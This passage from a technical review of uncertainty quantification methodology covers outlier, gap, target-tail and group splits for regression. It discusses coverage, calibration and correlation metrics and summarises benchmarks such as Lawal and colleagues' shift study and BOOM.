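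In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared 13 scores on 26 datasets and found that they often contradicted each other, which lets a researcher pick whichever makes a method look good. Choosing the scores before seeing any results protects against this. One of the two scores they found most dependable, the coverage width-based criterion, is awkward for outlier splits because its value can depend mostly on a constant, $\eta$, that the tester chooses. The criterion takes the average interval width as a share of the target's range and, if coverage falls below the intended level $\lambda$, multiplies it by $1+e^{\eta(\lambda-\text{coverage})}$. For the narrow version's 42% coverage on outliers, the multiplier is about 126 with $\eta=10$ and about 30 billion with $\eta=50$.

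Expected calibration error averages the gap between intended and actual coverage over several levels. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that it isn't a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster can do as well or better by reporting something other than the true distribution. For example, a model that ignores the features and always predicts the overall distribution of targets has no calibration error on in-distribution data. Tohme and colleagues report calibration errors for both losses, apparently on random splits. Deep ensembles have the lower error on five datasets and the tolerance loss on four, so there's no sign of a general difference in width. They don't report calibration errors for the outlier splits, where these would have tested their explanation directly.

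### Can the model rank its own errors?

The adaptive version beats the other two because its $\sigma$ is large where its errors are large. This is commonly measured by the Spearman correlation between predicted standard deviation and absolute error, which compares only their rankings. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) uses it for models that predict the energies of groups of atoms. Multiplying every $\sigma$ by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, so widening all the intervals this way can't improve it. For the same reason, it can't detect overconfidence, so it has to be reported alongside coverage.

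Even an ideal model won't have a Spearman correlation close to 1. The adaptive version's $\sigma$ is the exact standard deviation of each error, yet its correlation is only 0.31 with 10% outliers, because a prediction with a large $\sigma$ can still be nearly right by chance. With 50% outliers, the correlation rises to 0.51 even though the model is the same. Correlations are therefore comparable only between models evaluated on the same test set. For the narrow and wide versions, the correlation is undefined because a constant $\sigma$ gives no ranking.

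The correlation over both test sets together mostly measures whether the model distinguishes outliers from inliers, while the correlation over the outliers alone measures whether it can tell bad predictions from acceptable ones among unusual inputs. Even the adaptive version cannot make this second distinction, since it gives every outlier the same $\sigma$.

A confidence curve plots the error of the predictions that remain as the tester discards those with the largest $\sigma$, a few per cent at a time. With 10% outliers, discarding the most uncertain tenth of the adaptive version's predictions reduces the RMSE from 1.34 to 1. A team that can send doubtful concrete mixes to a laboratory can use the curve to see how much accuracy it would gain from a given number of tests.

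Some testers instead measure how well the uncertainty estimate $\sigma$ separates the held-out rows from the in-distribution ones, usually by AUC. This test, called OOD detection, is a poor fit for an outlier split. The anomaly score that made the split has an AUC of 1 by construction, even though it contains no information about the target. A high AUC for $\sigma$ means that $\sigma$ closely reproduces the anomaly detector's split, which is useful only if the model is less accurate on the rows the detector selected.

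*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OOD detection ranks uncertainty methods in the same order as other tests do. The standard of comparison was regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect model would avoid. If noise at some input makes an average squared error of 4 unavoidable and the model's average squared error is 5, its regret there is 1. Most datasets have only one target per input, which isn't enough to compute regret. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used image collections in which several people had labelled each picture, and treated the spread of labels as the true distribution. One of these was CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images.

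One study ranked fourteen methods by how well each one's epistemic estimate identified the inputs with high regret, and again by how well it detected images from other sources (OOD detection). On CIFAR-10H the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.18 when those images resembled the originals and 0.04 when they didn't. Chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain this, because the regret rankings from two random seeds correlated at 0.93. Across another group of real-world image datasets, the median correlation between regret and OOD detection was 0.21.

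These results are mainly about image classification and may not carry over to tables of concrete mixes. The closest thing to regression in the study is a dataset of faces with people's guesses of each person's age, scored by absolute error. The rankings on that dataset agreed moderately, at 0.64 and 0.47. The foreign images were drawings, dolls and animals in one case and general photographs in the other, all much further from a face than an unusual mix is from an ordinary one. The regret ranking also uses only in-distribution images, so the study doesn't show how well any method estimates its error on the foreign ones.

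A small artificial regression problem in the same paper shows why disagreement is possible even with perfect knowledge. One region of the input has a rapidly oscillating target and little noise, another has few training points, and a third has a lot of noise. The best way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag the region with few training points. Minimising regret means flagging the places where the model is wrong, and minimising total error means flagging the noisy region.

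The results are more encouraging for anyone without repeated labels, because regret agreed closely with selective prediction, the task that a confidence curve measures. The rankings correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on the faces. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this agreement to total error and regret happening to rise and fall together in those datasets, and on one dataset the correlation dropped to 0.25. For a typical outlier split, the confidence curve is still a better guide than detection AUC, because it at least uses the model's errors.

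### Results over a range of outlier shares

Which model scores best often depends on the share of outliers in the test set, so the clearest report shows the score for every share. This takes no extra experiments for NLL, the interval score or coverage, because the score on a mixed test set is the average of the scores on the two separate sets, weighted by their shares, as it is for average errors. Plotted against the share of outliers, each model's score is a straight line, and two lines cross at most once. Correlations and confidence curves don't average this way, so the tester has to recompute them on test sets mixed in the required proportions.

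| Share of outliers | Narrow | Wide | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 | 2.07 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 2.12 | 1.53 |
| 25% | 2.42 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 3.42 | 2.30 | 1.97 |
| 100% | 5.42 | 2.52 | 2.52 |

The share of outliers at which one method starts to do better than another is more useful to a builder than a statement that one is more robust. We can estimate it roughly by treating the random-split scores of Tohme and colleagues as inlier scores from the same trained models. On this estimate, the tolerance loss does better than deep ensembles once outliers exceed 4% of inputs on Wine, 15% on Yacht, 41% on Energy and 95% on Kin8nm. Taken at face value, its advantage on Kin8nm outliers would matter only to someone whose inputs were almost all anomalous. The real thresholds could be very different, given the mismatched training settings and missing error bars.

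The crossing point needs a confidence interval, which the tester can get by bootstrapping the rows of both test sets and recomputing the crossing point each time. With around a hundred rows in each set, the interval will often be wide, and if it includes both 5% and 60%, the tester can't tell from the test which model to deploy. The plot is also valid only if a higher share of outliers in deployment means more of the same kinds of outliers. If a new supplier brings in kinds of concrete that the dataset never contained, the right-hand end of the line doesn't measure performance on them.

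## How different uncertainty methods behave on unfamiliar inputs

Where training data are dense, a method can use its own errors to learn how wide an interval should be. An outlier split removes the training data from one region, so the method has no errors to learn from there, and the interval's width depends on assumptions built into the method. These assumptions differ a lot between methods, so the methods fail in different ways.

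The most detailed evidence comes from a benchmark that Lawal and colleagues released in October 2026, which covers 12 methods and seven engineering datasets. It splits the data by a chosen physical variable, such as the age of concrete, rather than by an anomaly score. The scramjet experiments do use an isolation forest, but they compare only three models and evaluate uncertainty estimates by their correlation with error.

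### What each method assumes where it has no data

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw from a large family of functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate, and the correlation fades with distance. Far from the data, the prediction returns to a prior mean and the uncertainty to a prior standard deviation $s$. With the most common kernel and a single noise-free training point at distance $d$, the standard deviation is

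$$\sigma(d)=s\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}},$$

where $\ell$ is the kernel's length-scale. At a distance of one length-scale, this is 80% of $s$. If the length-scale were four times as long, the same test point would get only 25% of $s$. Both $\ell$ and $s$ usually come from fitting the training data. Apart from noise, $s$ is also the maximum, so a target many multiples of $s$ from the prior mean falls outside the interval however unfamiliar its input is.

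A deep ensemble flags an input as unfamiliar when its networks disagree. Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which make their predictions piecewise linear, so each network's mean continues in a straight line once it is far enough beyond the data. Suppose the true curve is $y=x^2$ and every network fits it well up to some cut. Beyond the cut, each network continues in a straight line with about the correct slope at the cut, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 across networks. At a distance $\delta$ past the cut, the predictions have a standard deviation of $0.1\delta$, but the error of their average is $\delta^2$. The error is therefore one standard deviation at $\delta=0.1$ and five at $\delta=0.5$. The ensemble ranks these points perfectly by risk, but its intervals soon become too narrow to contain the true value.

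Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets a spread of predictions from one network. It runs the same input through the network perhaps 100 times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and combines the results as an ensemble would. A Bayesian neural network trained by variational inference instead learns a normal distribution for each weight and samples whole networks from these distributions. Both methods usually extrapolate in straight lines too, and their spread depends partly on the chosen dropout rate or prior.

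Decision trees divide the inputs by a series of thresholds and predict one value in each resulting region, or leaf. Every input beyond the outermost threshold on a feature falls into the same leaf as the nearest training data, so the prediction stays constant from there on. The intervals from quantile regression forests and NGBoost also stay constant, because a quantile regression forest takes its interval from the training targets in the leaves and NGBoost uses trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation.

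Quantile methods predict the two ends of the interval directly, for example the values that 2.5% and 97.5% of targets should fall below. They describe how targets scatter around the fitted function but not how uncertain the function is. On unfamiliar inputs, a quantile network therefore extrapolates both ends of the interval, with no second network's predictions to compare against its own.

Conformal prediction corrects any of these models' intervals using errors on held-back rows. The simplest version adds the same margin to every prediction. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) widens a predicted quantile band, and a conformal Gaussian process multiplies the process's standard deviation by a factor. All three methods calculate the correction from ordinary rows, so their intervals on unusual rows are only as reliable as the underlying model.

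### Coverage at three levels of shift

Gustafsson and colleagues showed in 2023 how coverage falls as a shift grows. In their cell-counting task, the test images contained 1 to 200 cells, and the researchers narrowed the range in the training images in steps from 1–200 to 50–150. For an ensemble of Gaussian networks, the coverage of 90% intervals fell from close to 90% to about 59%.

Lawal and colleagues did something similar for tabular data. They chose a variable and a threshold for each dataset, trained on one side, and tested on the other:

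| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on under hard shift | Test rows available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Age up to 28 days | Older than 28 days | 281 |
| Energy | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 240 |
| Power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 2,388 |
| Yacht | Froude number (relative speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 88 |
| Naval | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 2,652 |
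| C-MAPSS (turbofan engines) | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 24,720 |
| Air Quality | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date on | 2,573 |

For the mildest of the three levels, they split the training side at random. For the soft shift they assigned rows to training by a weighted coin toss. A row with an average value of the variable had a 50% chance of going into training, and a row one standard deviation above average had an 18% chance. The training and test sets then overlap, but the test set has more high values. (C-MAPSS has no such variable, so there they put 20% of the engines from the two-fault set into training.)

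The hard shift on the first five datasets resembles an outlier split in that training and test inputs don't overlap. But its test rows lie beyond one threshold, whereas an outlier split holds out rows around all the edges of the data. The concrete dataset also has 281 mixes older than 28 days, more than a quarter of the total, so an outlier split that holds out 103 rows would leave at least 178 of them in training. The coverage figures below are therefore not forecasts for an outlier split, but the reasons for the failures should still apply. On the last two datasets, training and test inputs overlap and the shift is conditional.

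The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals over the seven datasets, with five repeats of each experiment. Widths and point errors (RMSE) are fractions of each dataset's target range.

| Method | Coverage, random | Coverage, soft | Coverage, hard | Width, hard | Point error, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
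| MC dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Split conformal (trees) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| CQR (trees) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
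| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Weighted CQR (trees) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88, where it answers | 0.36 | 0.19 |

On the random split, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test targets on every dataset. Under hard shift, weighted CQR returned no answer for most points, and the average coverage of the other 11 methods ranged from 40% for NGBoost to 75% for the conformal Gaussian process. Their coverage averaged 46% under extrapolation, compared with 81% under conditional shift.

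The averages in the table make the soft shift look mild, but coverage is lower for some groups of inputs. Lawal and colleagues divided each test set into groups, such as bands of concrete age, and found that for most methods, coverage was 5 to 10 points lower in the worst group than overall. Deep ensembles covered 91% of targets overall and 81% in their worst group.

Most of the lost coverage is associated with larger errors. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, the growth in point error and the loss of coverage had a Spearman correlation of 0.74, roughly as expected if intervals hardly widen. If errors are normally distributed around zero and a 95% interval keeps its width, coverage falls to 84% when errors grow 1.4-fold, as they typically did on Power plant, to 41% when they grow 3.6-fold, as on Concrete, and to 2% when they grow 70-fold, as on Yacht.

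A statistical test of the methods' ranks on the interval score detected no systematic difference under hard shift ($p=0.63$). No method had the best score on more than two datasets. Lawal and colleagues describe the rankings as dissolving under hard shift, but this slightly overstates the result, because the same test found no difference on the random split either ($p=0.23$), and with seven datasets it could easily miss a real one.

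### Why the intervals miss

The problem with trees is clearest on the Energy dataset. Heating load rises with the share of glazing, and the models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing. At 40%, the average load was 25.4 kWh per square metre, but both the quantile forest and CQR predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. All the tree-based methods that always return an interval covered between 2% and 4% of the test buildings and none of the test yachts. Conformal correction made almost no difference because it widened the intervals by an amount suited to 25% glazing.

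Tree-based methods nevertheless had the smallest average point errors under hard shift, while the quantile network and the deep ensemble had the largest. Tree-based methods extrapolate with a constant, which keeps their predictions near the training range, whereas a straight line can continue far beyond it. The straight line worked well on Energy, where the deep ensemble predicted 24.5. How well a method extrapolates depends on whether its assumption fits the physics behind the data.

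The Gaussian process predicted 21.9 on Energy, further from the truth than the trees' predictions, because it was returning to its prior mean. Its interval also widened, which is how the Gaussian-process methods got the highest coverage in the table. These intervals can be too wide to be useful. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process covered every Naval test row, but its intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of the target.

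Deep ensembles failed roughly as the parabola example suggests. The networks' predictions differed more where errors were larger, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.65 across datasets between interval width and absolute error, but on average the intervals contained only 60% of the true values. The median correlation was about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods. Split conformal intervals have a constant width, so they can't widen where errors are larger.

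Multiplying an ensemble's standard deviations by a constant might therefore restore much of its coverage. Lawal and colleagues didn't test this, and the right constant is hard to find without targets from the new region. In the parabola example, the 95% interval starts to miss the true value about 0.2 from the cut. Multiplying the standard deviations by five moves that point to about 1.

The Gaussian process lost its advantage on Air Quality, where a cheap sensor calibrated on data from March to November was used to measure carbon monoxide through the winter. Its coverage there was about 0.71, among the lowest of all the methods. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range on any one feature, so they were not far from the training data and there was little to make the intervals widen. The relation between the sensor's response and the gas had changed, which an outlier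 split on the sensor's inputs wouldn't have tested.

### Tuning on ordinary rows

Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only the training side of each dataset, as an outlier split also requires. They tried 3 to 12 configurations per method and kept the one that scored best on a random fifth of the training rows, using the interval score in all but one case.

Improvement on the validation rows correlated with improvement on the test set at 0.33 on the random split, 0.40 under soft shift, and 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned configuration beat the default in 59% of cases on the random split and 58% under soft shift, but only 49% under hard shift, which is no better than chance. The 280 cases behind each figure come from the same seven datasets, so they provide less evidence than 280 independent cases would.

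Tuning under hard shift had large effects that happened to cancel out. On Naval, choosing kernels by their performance on the validation rows cut the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 and made its interval score about five times worse. On Energy, it raised the same method's coverage from 0.25 to 0.72 and improved its score by 60%. Two kernels can fit the training range equally well but behave quite differently outside it, and validation rows from inside the range can't show which one will do better there.

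Tuning might help more on an outlier split than it did here, since many of the held-out rows lie just past the cut. Relying on one configuration would still be unwise. A tester can report results for two or three kernels or network sizes to show how much a method's result depends on that choice.

### Weighted conformal prediction and abstention

Weighted conformal prediction is the only one of the 12 methods that can decline to give an interval. It weights the error of every held-back calibration row $x_j$ by the density ratio $w(x_j)$ from the section on shift. The test row $x$ gets a weight too, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. A 95% interval is therefore infinite whenever

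$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+\sum_j w(x_j)}>0.05,$$

that is, when the test row weighs more than a nineteenth of all the calibration rows together. An infinite interval amounts to abstaining. Even if all weights are equal, the method needs at least 19 calibration rows before it can answer.

The density ratio is unknown in practice, so Lawal and colleagues estimated it with a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs. The method therefore uses the test set's features, though not its targets, before making any predictions. Other methods don't have this information, so a tester should report that this method uses it.

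Under hard shift, weighted CQR abstained on 85% of test points on average, and on 98% across the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is right on those five, because errors on the training side of the split give no information about errors beyond it. On C-MAPSS it abstained on 37% of points and covered 97% of the rest, and on Air Quality it abstained on 68% and covered 95% of the rest. No theorem guarantees that coverage, since reweighting the inputs can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and target.

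The few answers the method gives under extrapolation can also be wrong. On Concrete, it answered for only about eight mixes per repeat and covered 67% of them. All five repeats used the same 281 test mixes, so this result may be based on not many more than eight different mixes. The coverage of 0.88 in the table is an average over only the four datasets on which the method gave any answers.

Under soft shift, the cause of abstention is a shortage of useful calibration rows. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this. If $p_j$ is the share of the total calibration weight that belongs to row $j$, then

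$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) is 100 for 100 rows with equal weights, and it approaches 1 if a single row has nearly all the weight. On Energy, where the ESS was 12, the method abstained on 54% of points, compared with at most 1% on each of the four datasets with an ESS above 120. Lawal and colleagues designed the soft shift themselves, so they could compute the exact weights on six datasets. The method abstained slightly more often with exact weights (28%) than with estimated ones (26%), so poor weight estimates don't explain the abstentions.

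They recommend reporting the effective sample size (ESS) with every use of the method, but the ESS is a poor warning of extrapolation. On Concrete, it fell only from 73 on the random split to 60 under hard shift, while the abstention rate rose from 1% to 97%. The ESS formula includes only calibration rows, but under hard shift the test row's own weight becomes very large, which the abstention rate shows directly.

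On an outlier split, a weighted method that works properly should abstain on most held-out rows. If it answers most of them, the density-ratio classifier may be faulty. In the earlier example with outliers on both sides of a normal distribution, a linear classifier can't separate inliers from outliers, so it would give every row about the same weight, and the method would return intervals of ordinary width for all the outliers. Lawal and colleagues included squares and products of the features in their classifier, which avoids this particular failure.

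Gustafsson and colleagues tried a simpler form of abstention. They modelled the density of the features that a network extracts from its training images, and withheld the prediction for any test image with a lower density than 95% of the validation images. In the cell-counting task with the narrowest training range, this raised coverage from 54% to 89%, but only 54% of the test images received a prediction. That share is close to ideal, because about half of the range of test counts lies outside the training range.

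The results on real images were much less encouraging. When a model trained on contracted hearts had to estimate the volume of a chamber in filled ones, the method withheld 29% of predictions, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The inputs that looked unfamiliar were mostly not the ones whose intervals missed the true value. Gustafsson and colleagues couldn't explain the contrast, though they suggest that real images may need a better density model.

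### Errors that every network shares

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members of an ensemble make. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that for this reason the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. The expected squared error at an input $x$ has three parts:

$$E\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\right]=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

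Bias is the gap between the true mean and the average prediction over many training sets and random starts. It often comes from regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Variance is how much predictions scatter around their average. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on disagreement between predictions leaves out the bias entirely. A deep ensemble also misses part of the variance, because all its networks train on the same data.

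Where there are training targets, the bias makes the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty too high. A network that learns its own variance by minimising the NLL includes both noise and systematic error in that variance, so on average the predicted variance is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean.

Five straight lines fitted to $y=x^2$, as in the section on shift, would all predict 0.62 if trained on unlimited inliers with a constant variance, so the spread between their predictions would be zero. Each would learn a variance of 0.46, which matches the average squared error on inliers, but that error comes from the lines' bias because the data contain no noise. On outliers the average squared error is 17.3, about 38 times the predicted variance. The learned variance widens the intervals enough to cover the bias around the training data but not elsewhere, which may partly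 explain why models that look calibrated on a random split become so overconfident on unusual inputs.

Jiménez and colleagues measured these quantities on simulated data with one feature. They trained 200 networks on 20 separate datasets, which gave a variance of 0.041 with 100 training points. A deep ensemble estimated this variance at 0.007. The ensemble's average bias was 0.147, or 0.022 when squared, which is three times its estimate of the epistemic variance. Some methods overestimated the variance, and one Bayesian approximation gave 4.2, about a hundred times too high. The simulations involve no distribution shift, so they don't show how much of the overconfidence in benchmarks like Lawal's comes from bias.

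### An isolation-forest split of scramjet simulations

*A fully GPU-based workflow for building physics emulators of hypersonic flows* tests three models on an outlier split. The isolation forest scored each engine on 16 design parameters, 15 for the geometry and one for the speed of the incoming air. Two models are deterministic: AB-UPT, which treats the flow field as a cloud of points, and a vision transformer, which divides it into a regular grid. The third uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a flow field step by step, so each new sample of noise gives a different prediction.

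| Model | Average gap | Pressure error, ordinary | Pressure error, held-out | Mach number error, ordinary | Mach number error, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | 24% | 2.14% | 3.13% | 0.82% | 0.99% |
| Vision transformer | 22% | 2.84% | 4.01% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Flow matching | 10% | 8.51% | 9.89% | 1.56% | 1.75% |

The gap is measured relative to each model's error on ordinary engines. Flow matching has a small gap, which the researchers describe as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but its pressure error on ordinary engines is more than twice that of either deterministic model on anomalous engines. An engineer who wants accurate pressures for an unusual engine would choose AB-UPT.

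The Mach number results show how a relative gap can mislead. Errors rose by nearly the same amount on held-out engines for all three models, between 0.17 and 0.19 percentage points. Dividing these increases by the errors on ordinary engines gives gaps of 21% for AB-UPT, 18% for the vision transformer and 12% for flow matching. Flow matching looks the most robust only because its error on ordinary engines is the largest. Similarly, adding 6.37 percentage points to AB-UPT's pressure error on every engine would make the model worse but shrink its gap from 46% to 12%, since the error would be 8.51% on ordinary engines and 9.50% on held-out ones.

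The evidence that flow matching has an advantage is stronger for its uncertainty estimates. For each held-out engine, the researchers compared the model's error in total pressure with the average variance of its predictions. The correlation was 0.80, the highest of the three models. Since all these engines are anomalous, the variance helps to separate the unusual designs that the model predicts well from those it predicts badly.

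But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the variance for each deterministic model came from three training runs, while flow matching used ten noise samples in each of three runs. A variance computed from three values is very noisy, which by itself would lower the correlation. The researchers call flow matching the most strongly calibrated model on total pressure, but a correlation doesn't show whether a model is overconfident. To find out whether the intervals are wide enough, they would have to compute the intervals' coverage on the held-out engines.

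## Other ways to hold out unfamiliar data

An anomaly score is one way to choose which rows to hold out. A tester can also hold out the middle of a feature's range, the extremes of the target, a whole group of related rows, everything beyond a physical threshold, or everything after a date. Two other options are to test on invented inputs and to keep an ordinary random split but measure the error on its unusual test rows separately.

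The Yacht dataset shows how much the choice matters. Its 308 rows come from 22 hulls tested at 14 speeds each. Five of the six features describe the hull's shape, so they are the same in all 14 rows for a hull. The sixth is the Froude number, a relative speed that runs from 0.125 to 0.45 in steps of 0.025. The target measures the hull's resistance in the water, which rises steeply with speed.

| Design | Test rows from Yacht | Number |
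|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random rows from about 17 of the hulls | 31 |
| Outlier split (isolation forest) | Probably the oddest hulls, mostly at their lowest and highest speeds | 31 |
| Gap split on speed | Every hull at 0.25 to 0.325, and a few rows at 0.225 and 0.35 | 103 |
| Target-tail split | The highest resistances, nearly all at 0.425 and 0.45 | 31 |
| Group split | Two hulls at all 14 speeds | 28 |
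| Threshold on speed | Every hull above 0.35 | 88 |
| Time split | Impossible, because the file has no dates | – |
| Uniform artificial inputs | None; the tester invents hulls and speeds | Any |
| Random split with labelled outliers | Random rows, with perhaps a tenth labelled as outliers | 62, about 6 of them outliers |

Unlike the group split, the outlier split can hold out an unusual hull's extreme speeds while leaving its middle speeds in training, so the model may already have trained on the hull it is tested on.

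### Gap splits

A gap split sorts the rows by one feature and holds out the middle third, so the model has to interpolate between the training data on either side. The design comes from a 2019 paper by Foong and co-authors on "in-between" uncertainty. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) applies it to each feature in turn. Its main table counts how often each method came first over 24 datasets, 12 originals and 12 copies with gaps, so it doesn't show how the gaps affected the results.

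A gap split holds out the rows with the most typical values of the chosen feature. If that feature is normally distributed, the gap extends only 0.43 standard deviations either side of the mean. An isolation forest would rarely flag these rows as anomalies, so a gap split is a useful complement to an outlier split.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one reason some methods are overconfident in a hole in the training data. Its method adds a fixed random function to each of ten trainable networks. Training cancels the random function at the training inputs, and whatever remains elsewhere makes the networks disagree. A random function from a small ReLU network is close to a straight line over the range of the data, so cancelling it on both sides of a hole also cancels it inside. Random cosine waves with a short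 length-scale vary within the hole, so the networks still disagree there.

They tested this on eight UCI datasets with ten gap splits each. An AUC measured how well the predicted standard deviation separated ordinary test rows from badly predicted rows in the hole, meaning those with errors above the 90th percentile of ordinary errors. It averaged 0.84 with cosine waves, 0.75 with ReLU functions and 0.73 for an ordinary ensemble trained on reweighted data. But the ensemble's standard deviation had the highest average correlation with the size of the error, 0.30 compared with 0.18 for the other two. On Power plant, cosine waves had an AUC of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.02, so a tester who reported only the AUC would have a far too favourable picture. (The correlations use the predictions of a network trained on the full dataset in place of the true targets, so they are approximate.)

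The choice of sorting feature matters a lot. Diaz-Bone and colleagues cycle through the features in order, so only one of Yacht's ten splits leaves a gap in the training data's speeds, and speed largely determines resistance. The other nine leave gaps in features of the hull's shape. An average over all ten mostly measures performance on unfamiliar hull shapes, so a tester should report results for each feature separately.

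Repeated values are another problem. Sorting Yacht by speed puts about 15 rows at 0.225 and 0.35 in the test set, while other rows at the same speeds remain in training. It is better to move the edges of the hole so that all rows with the same speed stay together. The split also removes a third of the data from training, so a fair comparison needs a control model trained on a random sample the size of the reduced training set.

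A gap split is the right test when data come from separate regimes and the model will be used on inputs between them. For example, an engine might be measured at idle and at full power but run mostly between the two.

### Target-tail splits

People who search for new molecules usually want one with a better property than any they know. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, built a benchmark for this by splitting on the target. For each property they

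1. fit a smooth density curve to all the values (a kernel density estimate);
2. read off the density at each molecule's own value;
3. hold out the molecules with the lowest densities;
4. draw a random in-distribution test set from the rest, and train on what remains.

Eight of the ten properties come from QM9, a database of about 134,000 small molecules with calculated properties, and for these the method holds out 10% of the molecules. The other two come from a set of 10,206 molecules, and for these it holds out 1,000. The held-out values usually lie in the two tails of a property's distribution. If the distribution has two peaks, the method can also hold out rare values between them, which a simple cut-off would miss.

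The benchmark compares 15 models, including a random forest, transformers that read a molecule as a string of text, and graph networks that use its bonds or the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. None did well on all ten properties. GotenNet, a three-dimensional graph network, had the lowest out-of-distribution error on seven, but that error was about three times its in-distribution error on average. The ratio ranged from 1.2 for zero-point vibrational energy to 6.8 for dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule.

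For most of the models that failed, predictions levelled off near the edge of the training range, so they showed that a molecule was extreme but not how extreme it was. RMSE shows this failure clearly, but $R^2$, the share of the targets' variance that a model explains, can hide it. Suppose the two tails centre on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that predicts −2 for every molecule in the lower tail and 2 for every molecule in the upper tail has an $R^2$ of 0.98 over both tails together, though it explains none of the variance within either. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore compute $R^2$ in each tail and average the two.

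Selecting on a noisy target makes even a correct model underpredict the extremes, as the section on shift showed. QM9's values are calculated, so they have no measurement noise, but missing information has the same effect. The dipole moment depends on where the atoms are, and a model given only the bonds can at best predict an average over the possible arrangements. The levelling-off in its predictions may therefore be partly correct given its inputs. GotenNet uses the geometry, so its poor result on dipole moment needs another explanation.

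One experiment comes close to a control for whether held-out examples are hard to predict in themselves or only because they are absent from training. Antoniuk and colleagues added up to 5,000 of the held-out QM9 molecules to the training data of Chemprop, a graph network that takes only bonds as input, and tested it on 5,000 other held-out molecules. The error fell for seven of the eight properties, even with small additions, so absence from training had caused part of it. The exception was dipole moment, which fits the explanation that the model's input lacks information needed to predict it.

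Some of the other results need careful reading:

- Choosing the best of 50 random Chemprop configurations reduced the out-of-distribution error by 60% for density. The choice used the test molecules themselves, so 60% is an optimistic figure.
- On 4,200 laboratory measurements of how molecules divide between octanol and water, the error of a model called Regression Transformer rose only from 1.14 to 1.16 on the held-out tails. Chemprop's more than doubled, from 0.46 to 1.05, but was still lower.
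- Pretraining on large collections of molecules cut the in-distribution error of three transformers by 12% to 35%, with a negligible effect on their out-of-distribution error.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, saw a similar pattern with the same kind of QM9 split. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model pretrained to predict the forces between atoms improved accuracy over training from scratch by 17.8% in distribution but only 5.6% out of distribution. When they continued the force training alongside the new task, accuracy improved by 17.3% in distribution and 17.1% out of distribution.

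They describe this as closing the generalization gap, but only the gap between the two improvements closed. If the out-of-distribution error was three times the in-distribution error before, reducing both by 17% leaves it three times as large.

A target-tail split is a good test for models that will be used to search for extreme outcomes, but a poor test of unfamiliar inputs, because a molecule with an extreme property can have an ordinary structure. BOOM's two metrics also score only point predictions, so its results don't show whether any model's uncertainty estimates would have helped users spot unreliable predictions.

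### Groups, clusters, thresholds and dates

A group split holds out every row that shares an identity, such as a hull, a patient or a factory. It suits a model that will be used on new members of the same population. The split is easy to repeat. On Yacht, the tester can hold out each of the 22 hulls in turn and compute an error bar from the spread of the 22 scores. The sample size for that error bar is 22, however many rows each hull has. A held-out group may be no harder to predict than the rest. Yacht's hulls, for example, are variations on one parent design, so a held-out hull may closely resemble one in the training set.

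If no column identifies the groups, a clustering algorithm can form them from the features. Zhang and colleagues mention benchmarks for crystals that hold out one chemical composition or one cluster at a time. Test sets for molecules often consist of whole families that share a core structure (a scaffold split) or of the most recently added molecules.

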